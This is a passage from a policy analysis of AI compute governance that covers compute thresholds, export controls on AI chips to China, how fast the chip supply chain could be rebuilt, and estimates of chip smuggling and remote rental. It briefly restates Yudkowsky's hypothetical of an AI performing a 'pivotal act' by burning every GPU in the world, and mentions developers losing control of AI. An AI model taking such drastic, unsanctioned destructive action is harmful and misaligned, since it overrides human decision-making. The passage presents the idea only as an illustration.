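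Defenders of thresholds make more modest claims than Hooker's criticism might suggest. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call them one tool among many and would also test what models can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk but says it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. It adds that requiring developers only to register places little burden on them. These replies defend thresholds as a way to identify which developers to examine, and early warning requires only that.

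Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also argues that thresholds and export controls reward people for finding ways to use less compute, and so speed up the efficiency gains that undermine them. Sastry and colleagues agree that the incentive exists but doubt that it adds much, since every developer already wants to get more out of its chips.

### Whether controls build up a rival's industry

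Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of export controls, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need" and that its main chip designer, Huawei, was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. In December 2026 he told members of Congress that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He added, in prepared remarks printed in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, that if the world builds on American technology, the American government will have more say over who gets the most advanced systems.

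Huang has a stake in the debate. When he lobbied senators in 2025, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away and said he didn't consider Huang an objective source, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Huang's claim that China has enough chips is also hard to reconcile with a report in The Straits Times that Chinese buyers of the latest domestic chips faced waits of more than a year in November 2025.

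People with no financial interest in Nvidia also make a similar argument. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told the newspaper that Chinese chips still lagged behind, but that he and his colleagues saw the curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. They think this would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, there would be fewer companies outside its borders through which to govern AI by controlling chips.

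That last drawback creates a conflict between the two groups who favour controls. Export controls exploit the concentrated supply chain that MIRI's inspectors would also depend on, but they give China a reason to end that concentration by building its own chip industry. If the controls slow China for several years but it then completes that industry, a later treaty would be harder to verify.

It is uncertain how much of this the controls cause, because China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. The Straits Times reports that Beijing has urged companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. This suggests that Beijing is willing to give up foreign chips for independence whether or not Washington forces it to. McGuire, however, read an earlier refusal as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Measuring the backlash would require estimating how fast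 Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls, and the two sides assume different answers.

Selling or renting chips to China instead of restricting them also has problems. This could in principle give the United States leverage, because the US could later cut off the supply, but Miller says the Trump administration did little to develop that leverage while the rental market grew.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

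A government that decides who may use large clusters gains power over a resource that much of the economy needs. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposals. Officials could abuse the power or use it to entrench themselves, and established companies could lobby them to keep competitors out. Reports from cloud providers might expose trade secrets or customers' private work. If an authority could switch off chips remotely, a hacker might learn to do it too. If several parties had to approve each large training run, each of them would have a veto over new technology. Heim and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the Sastry paper, conclude that "some things are better ungoverned".

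Their main reply is to keep the controls narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough of them for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024 would have cost at least $100 million (roughly $500 million at the prices and chip speeds they assume), far beyond the means of any individual, university laboratory or start-up. Checks on cloud customers could apply only to the largest buyers and use records that providers already keep. New technology might eventually let an inspector check whether a training run broke the rules without learning anything else about it.

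They would also reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. Regulators would review the rules at least once a year. The law would limit what they could ask for, and courts could overturn their decisions.

These are good answers for a reporting law aimed at a few very large companies, but much weaker ones for a halt. The draft treaty's registration threshold is low enough to cover many universities and start-ups, and its research limits would require officials to monitor individual scientists. As methods improved, a regulator trying to hold capabilities down would have to control smaller and smaller machines. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, which protects privacy, but they accept that some dangerous capabilities will then eventually be within reach of hardware that nobody controls. This is one reason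 their controls are temporary.

### Whether a temporary measure is worth having

Slowing development may be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it forever, just as a flood barrier that will eventually fail can still give a town time to evacuate. Anyone who opposes hardware controls because they only delay development must also show that the delay is useless or does more harm than good.

A hypothetical example shows how the value of a delay can change. Suppose a dangerous capability is certain to arrive, and that it would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it came today. If each year of preparation cut that risk by a tenth, a two-year delay would reduce it to about 16%. But if the controls also turned open competition into secret programmes, and this raised the remaining risk by a quarter, the risk would return to about 20%, and any benefits of the technology would still arrive two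 years later.

Besides showing that China is short of chips, supporters therefore need evidence that the shortage holds back models, that somebody uses the time to make AI safer or society better defended, and that the controls don't speed up a rival industry enough to cancel the gain. The reports from November 2026 are relevant to the first point. On the second, Sastry and colleagues explain what governments could do with the time, but this is not evidence that any government is doing it.

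The critics need to show that even strict controls would delay development by only months, or that longer delays would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure comes from a period when developers were publishing weights and Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips, so it doesn't establish what stricter controls could achieve. Their case also depends on resilience working in time against the worst dangers, including any that come from AI systems themselves. Better-defended hospitals would not contain a superintelligence, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously will find this part of the case unconvincing.

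### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much liberty to give up for protection against an uncertain danger. The rest turn on questions of fact, which also divide both groups from MIRI:

1. How long would a country need to produce AI chips in quantity after losing its clusters or its foreign suppliers?
2. How many existing chips would governments fail to find?
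3. Could inspectors recognise a forbidden training run in a declared data centre, and could they find an undeclared one?
4. Could a project train a leading model on chips spread over many small sites, and how much slower would it be?
5. How quickly is the compute needed for a given capability falling, and could limits on research slow the fall?
6. When governments restricted other technologies, how much delay did they get, and did they drive rivals to build their own?
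7. Would governments detect a secret project and agree to act against it before it finished?

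## Rebuilding after clusters are destroyed: chip factories and their suppliers

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used "burn all GPUs" as an example of what an AI might have to do to prevent a catastrophe. He expected that soon after one group built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a person can), others would too, and one of them would lose control of its AI, which would kill everyone. The first group would therefore need its AI to perform a "pivotal act". *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a digest of Yudkowsky's essay, describes this as a difficult step that keeps more such systems from being built. In his example, the AI uses tiny machines to find and burn every GPU in the world.

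Yudkowsky did not advocate this. He wrote that making an AI do it safely would be needlessly hard, and that he chose it to show roughly how powerful an AI must be to stop other developers. The example also raises the simpler question of how long the world would take to replace every large cluster if they were all destroyed and nothing else changed.

### How quickly factories would replace the lost chips

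Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every d months, and ignore the few that wear out. If the stock is S on the day of the destruction, the factories were going to add another S over the next d months, because that is what doubling means. If they carry on as planned, they make those chips anyway, and the stock is back to S after d months. More generally, t months after the destruction they have made

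S × (2^(t/d) − 1),

which equals S when t = d.

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This estimate covers new sales rather than total computing power, but if sales grow steadily for long enough, the total grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, and an older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 implies a doubling every seven months. The calculations here use nine months, the longest of these doubling times, for d.

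Production estimates also suggest that if every AI chip had been destroyed at the end of 2025, Nvidia alone could have replaced their computing power in about a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by then at about 20 million H100e. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100e in 2026. The comparison is rough because the two estimates measure chip speed slightly differently.

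The delay would also shrink over time, because each year's production is much larger than the last. The table compares the stock after a single act of destruction with what it would otherwise have been, assuming d is nine months.

| Time since the destruction | Stock, compared with what was lost | How far behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | the same | 9 months |
| 18 months | 3 times | just under 4 months |
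| 27 months | 7 times | under 2 months |

Recovery would probably be slower than this. If output stayed at its level on the day of the destruction, replacing the stock would take d ÷ ln 2, or about 13 months. Owners would then need time to install the chips, and Epoch AI considers lags of one or two quarters between sale and use. Investors might also refuse to fund clusters that somebody could destroy again. AI companies' capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and lenders would not sustain that without some prospect of profit. A government that wanted a cluster for its own security would not need it to be profitable.

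A covert project also doesn't have to wait for the whole stock to recover. Nvidia makes 23 million H100e a year, or about 63,000 a day, so less than two days' output would fill a cluster of 100,000 H100e, the largest size in the MIRI drafters' table.

Destroying clusters therefore has a lasting effect only if chip production also stops. Stopping production alone would work too, but slowly, because existing clusters could go on training models for much of a chip's typical lifespan, which Epoch AI puts at three to six years.

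### The supply chain

To stop production, an enforcer would have to close at least one step that nobody else could replace. The table covers the five main steps. The times are examples of how long companies have taken or expect to take, and rebuilding after a disaster could be faster or slower.

| Step | Main suppliers | Guide to the time needed | What a secret copy would need |
|---|---|---|---|
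| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Little, if the design files survive | The files or experienced engineers, and a factory that suits the design |
| Lithography machines | ASML alone for the most advanced type | About 18 years from ASML's first prototype to chips on sale | Light sources, mirrors and precision parts that very few companies make |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | More than four years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona | A large, extremely clean factory with many kinds of machine, steady power and pure chemicals |
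| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About three years for a large expansion planned in China | A memory factory and equipment for stacking its chips |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Poorly documented, but probably less than for fabrication | Equipment that joins the parts accurately and with few failures |

Chip design is the easiest step to recover because its product is information. But engineers fit each design to a particular factory's process, so someone who stole Nvidia's files could not simply hand them to a less advanced factory.

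Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into chips. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers first sold chips made with the technology in 2019. ASML's suppliers are also hard to replace. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to make and align, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

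Fabrication turns the printed patterns into working transistors by repeatedly coating and etching the wafer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. TSMC had the money, the permits, ASML's machines and decades of experience, so a company without them would probably take longer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips. A factory places these stacks beside the processor on a base that carries thousands of tiny wires. A mistake in this step, called packaging, can ruin several expensive parts at once. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

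Closing some parts of the supply chain would stop chip production sooner than closing others. If ASML, which makes the lithography machines, stopped work, TSMC could keep printing chips with the machines it already owns until they needed parts it could not get. Closing TSMC's factories or the memory makers' would stop most new chips within months. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it, so some chips would keep arriving for about that long. Lithography would have more effect on how long a shutdown lasted, because newcomers have found it the hardest part of the chain to copy.

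### What China can make openly

China's attempt to copy the chip supply chain is the best available test of how hard that is. Its government has backed the attempt for years, and most of the companies involved operate openly. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and outside estimates of how many it makes have differed by a factor of four.

| Source of estimate | AI chips in 2025 | AI chips in 2026 |
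|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 | none given |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | none given |
| McGuire, main case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire collected the first three estimates in December 2025 and, to be safe, set his high case at double the largest of them. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 equals that high case, so the first estimates were probably too low. But the two analyses nearly agree about computing power in 2026. McGuire's high case puts Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI puts it slightly below 4%, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

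Some of this output relies on foreign parts. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year. About 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and 750,000 would use slower memory that Chinese factories could supply. The rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

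Memory is therefore the tightest limit on Chinese production. CXMT, China's main memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could then make around 1 million H100e a year, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

By then the processors themselves would be more of a constraint. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest processors, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its 2026 chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get much beyond this generation before the end of the decade. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and later stacking processors, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

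By these figures, China is losing the race, but absolute output matters more for enforcing a halt. At its estimated 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 23 years to replace the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, but it could fill a cluster of 100,000 H100e in six weeks. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. An American official who wants to stay ahead might be reassured that this is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Output on that scale would still worry an inspector enforcing a halt, because the whole world had only about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025.

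China already runs large clusters of Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. At the 40% utilisation assumed for the example cluster, the data centre would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days.

However, training on these chips is harder than their speed suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to unstable and badly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years but to accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they have to. A country that had lost all its Nvidia chips would have to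 use domestic ones, which would give its engineers a strong reason to fix the software.

### Lithography in China

SMIC can make Ascend chips without EUV by using an older technology, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, in which water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. One exposure can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip (the figure names a generation of technology and is not a measurement). By exposing the same layer several times, a factory can reach the 7-nanometre generation, but this causes more alignment errors, and the factory has to discard more chips. Nvidia's last chip of that generation was the A100, released in 2020.

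China bought most of its DUV machines from ASML but is now starting to make its own. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that the programme has reached limited commercial production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, but finds Chinese toolmakers much stronger in etching and coating. *Конкурент ASML* (bin.ua), a Ukrainian report citing The Information, says the Chinese manufacturer plans to make about 20 machines in 2027. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have held back production.

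Forecasts of when these machines will matter differ widely. The same report cites an analysis in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in June 2026 that Chinese immersion machines would not be in commercial use until the mid-2030s. Yet SMIC, CXMT and another Chinese chipmaker were due to receive their first machines in 2026. The difference may be partly about what counts as commercial use, since a factory can spend many months testing a new machine before using it for mass production. Even so, a gap of nearly a decade shows that outsiders know little about the quality of the machines.

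China's own EUV machine is further off. At a Shanghai trade fair in October 2026, the company Landau Flint showed a prototype of the light source, a main component of an EUV machine. Its staff expected to need three to five years to prepare for series production, according to the Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company's low-power model produces more than 15 watts of EUV light, but commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) judges that China is well behind despite its claims of a breakthrough.

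### The EUV machine built in secret

A Reuters investigation found that engineers in Shenzhen had finished a complete prototype EUV machine in early 2025. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?* says that the project, part of a six-year Chinese national programme, had proceeded entirely in secret. Several former ASML engineers worked on it. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

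This weakens the claim that nobody could copy the supply chain in secret. Jacobs notes that ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach this stage, apparently unaware that it already had. Western intelligence agencies may have known more, but the public learned of the machine only some months after it was finished.

The story also shows the limits of secrecy, since people familiar with the project talked to Reuters. The engineers had salvaged parts from older machines by ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and Chinese buyers often got such machines at public auctions. An inspectorate that tracked used equipment and former ASML staff, as the MIRI draft would track AI researchers, would have had several chances to notice the project. The team also didn't have to hide the rest of the supply chain, because SMIC and Huawei were operating openly.

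The government aims to make chips with the prototype in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects domestic advanced lithography machines only after 2030. If the first chips come in 2030, they will have taken five years from a working prototype, even with a functioning chip industry to help, and mass production would take longer. A project that began after the world's chip factories were destroyed would lack that help. This evidence makes MIRI's guess that rebuilding the whole infrastructure might take a decade or more plausible, but nobody has ever had to do it.

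### A secret factory compared with a hidden share of a legal one

A covert project would not need a factory on TSMC's scale. The Ascend 950 uses two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 140 such dies. If half of these dies worked, each wafer would yield about 35 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100e. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would take fewer than 600 wafers for the processors, plus the memory. Large chip factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

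However, a small factory isn't proportionally easier to hide. Whether it makes 50 wafers a month or 50,000, it needs at least one of every important machine, engineers who can keep them all working and a supply of specialised chemicals. It would also need its own source of HBM, or a chip design that uses slower memory and is worse at training models. China has struggled with memory and lithography even though it recruits openly, advertises for suppliers and shows its products at trade fairs. Doing the same work in secret would be much harder, and nobody is known to have done it.

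Diverting chips from a legal factory looks more practical. The processes that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops, which even MIRI's treaty would allow. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers a month for phones, 600 wafers would be 6% of one month's output, or half a percent of a year's. A government might record the diverted wafers as defective. Satellite images of the factory would show nothing unusual, but the inspections that MIRI proposes should catch the diversion. The halt would therefore depend on inspectors having access to every factory advanced enough to make AI chips, including Chinese ones.

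A chip industry rebuilt openly could supply a forbidden project within a few years, but other governments would see it coming and could object, impose sanctions or use force. A secret one might escape their attention, but it would probably take much longer to become large enough and good enough to be useful. The hardest case for an enforcer is a country that builds openly for permitted purposes and then stops cooperating with inspectors. It would already have the factories and trained staff, and would need only enough time to make chips for one cluster.

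### What would survive the destruction

People who have built something once can usually rebuild it faster. ASML spent much of 2001 to 2019 finding out whether EUV lithography could work commercially, and nobody would have to find that out again. Engineers at TSMC, the memory makers and the AI companies would still know how to do their jobs, and chip designs and trained models would survive in backups.

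Older factories would also survive any attack limited to clusters and leading-edge plants. SMIC's plants would be especially important because they can make usable AI chips with DUV machines, but they depend on foreign servicing. According to bin.ua, a US House committee approved a bill in April 2026 that would ban ASML from selling new machines to SMIC and other named Chinese companies, and from servicing the machines they already have. Cutting off maintenance would wear down a factory without an attack, but the effect would gradually weaken as China's stock of home-made tools and spare parts grows.

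Some chips would not appear on any list of large clusters. Gaming processors are slower for AI work and harder to link together, but people own them in very large numbers, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals. Many data-centre chips are also in small clusters or belong to companies that few people think of as AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, so destroying only their clusters would have left most of that capacity intact.

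Some chips would not yet be in a cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered. If owners take one or two quarters to install them, between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Many would have been in warehouses, in transit or in half-finished buildings. If an attack on every working cluster had missed these chips, a covert project that obtained 1% of them would have had between 40,000 and 80,000 H100e without making any new ones.

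## Finding the chips that already exist: smuggling, registries and location checks

A covert project that can't make chips has to acquire existing ones. The fullest test so far of whether governments can prevent this is the American effort, begun in 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The buyers have plenty of money, and their government opposes the controls.

Finding chips would be easier in some ways under a treaty than under export controls, and harder in others. American officials can check sites inside China only with the Chinese government's agreement, and reselling the controlled chips is legal there. Companies in most other countries have been free to buy the same chips. MIRI's treaty would send inspectors everywhere and outlaw any unregistered cluster above 16 H100e. But those inspectors would also have to find chips that a government was hiding on its own territory, and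 smuggling figures are weak evidence of how well they would do that.

### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export rules. The first rule on AI chips dates from 7 October 2022, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The October 2023 revision tightened the limits and banned shipments to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

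Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, on terms that varied by country group. In April the Trump administration stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It allowed H20 sales again in July, but by then Beijing was discouraging them.

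In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, which opened the way to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. One condition is that a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

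China therefore has legal sources of American chips as well as illegal ones. Before the April 2025 restriction, its companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e. Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 imports has limited that newer legal source. An investigator who finds an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre still can't assume it was smuggled.

### Renting chips abroad

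The 2023 rule left a large gap because it banned chips shipped "for" a Chinese company without saying whether this included chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese customer used them over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

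The rule of 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips will go to a data centre giving companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores

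990 × 16 = 15,840,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a rounder figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

This threshold is low for an industry that builds clusters of 100,000 chips, but high for a treaty like MIRI's. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. In a year they would perform 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold.

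The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out the other main provisions. Data centres that work together as one pool of computing power count as one. Suppliers need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

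National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. For example, if a Thai data centre that served local banks switches to serving a large Chinese AI developer, its owner needs permission, regardless of who first imported the chips.

Enforcement depends heavily on paperwork. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's records of its checks on customers, including who owns or controls them, and must treat a refusal to provide these records as a warning sign. This should catch a Chinese company that rents under its own name, but one that rents through intermediaries is harder to catch, even though the rule also covers indirect access.

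The rule may also face a challenge in court. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Bureau asserts in the rule's preamble that the older wording always covered cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "contestable". The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the Bureau thought it needed a new law. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that such a bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

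Renting probably supplied more computing power than smuggling. The Institute for Progress puts the amount rented abroad at the end of 2026 at about 1 million H100e, which is more than the central estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. Most of the renters did not need to hide, because the American government had told providers that its export controls did not cover the service.

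### How many chips smugglers delivered

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It gives a 90% chance that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total. The figures leave out chips that Chinese customers rented abroad.

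Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. It used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain quantity and recording the spread of results.

| Estimate of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
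| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling.

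Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that list, and no court has yet established the facts of either. The allowance for unnoticed smuggling is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If all twelve allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000 H100e, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million.

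The resale estimate comes from reporting inside China. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising controlled chips online and talked to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops and talked to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The *Financial Times* reported that sales passed $1 billion in about three months in 2025, while the United States was restricting the H20.

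Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. It assumes a typical seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, so 100 sellers would handle between about 20,000 and 1.2 million. Reporters also wrote less about the number of sellers in 2025, when Epoch AI thinks most of the smuggling took place.

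The combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate because Epoch AI averages their simulated results, and an extreme value from one is usually paired with a moderate value from the other. This would be reasonable if the two estimates had unrelated errors. But five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets rely on journalists' sources, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined range.

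Agreement with earlier estimates is only weak support because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected its figure from a 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from the same work. All three estimates could therefore contain the same error about how much a typical seller sells.

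Even so, the best available guess is that smuggled chips in China amount to several hundred thousand H100e. If they make up a third of the country's computing power, China had a total of about 2 million H100e, or a tenth of the world's stock. The controls probably helped to keep China well behind the United States, but they did not keep its computing power below any absolute level that a treaty drafter would consider safe.

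### Cases and how long they take

Public records show much less smuggling than these estimates imply. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

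Together these total about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Its findings are better evidence that the routes exist than of how much trade they carry.

In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers went there and that the front company could not have stored or used what it was buying. Epoch AI estimates the full $2.5 billion worth at about 141,000 H100e. With the same mix of chips, the $510 million worth would be about 29,000 H100e, delivered in at most two months.

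The Megaspeed case is less clear. According to Bloomberg, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 (about 111,000 H100e) as allegedly diverted, but allows that possibly none reached China.

Some of the chips may never have left Malaysia. Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* relays a *New York Times* report that the Chinese company Alibaba used Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, through Megaspeed and a second company, Speedmatrix. The data centre's owner denies this. Malaysian officials are investigating whether anyone re-exported the chips. Two years into the affair, the public still does not know whether the 50,000 chips are in China or Malaysia.

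The American government was slow to act on its suspicions. The Department of Justice (2026) says the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the month Nvidia stopped selling to it. Prosecutors had announced no charges by mid-November 2026. Later that month Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which means it normally refuses licences to sell them controlled goods.

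The listing came seventeen months after the visit. If the missing chips had run as one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days.

The delay may have had causes other than a lack of evidence. MeriTalk reports a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of holding back despite repeated warnings. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The listing's effect is also disputed. McGuire says it does almost nothing because it omits a designation that would extend it to chips made abroad, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says another rule already covers those chips.

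The Department of Justice calls the government's record against chip smugglers "extremely strong" and counts 17 defendants in six other investigations. Those cases involve alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, but an indictment usually comes after the chips have gone. Epoch AI defends the fairly high detection rate it uses by noting that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, so investigators detect more than they intercept. To enforce a halt, investigators would need to intercept the chips, or at least find them before a training run finished.

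The Bureau also has few people to send. In 2025 CNAS reported that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That number may have changed, but one officer could not have checked every data centre in a region importing tens of thousands of chips. A treaty inspectorate could be much larger, and a few hundred more inspectors would cost little compared with the $2.5 billion involved in the Super Micro case alone.

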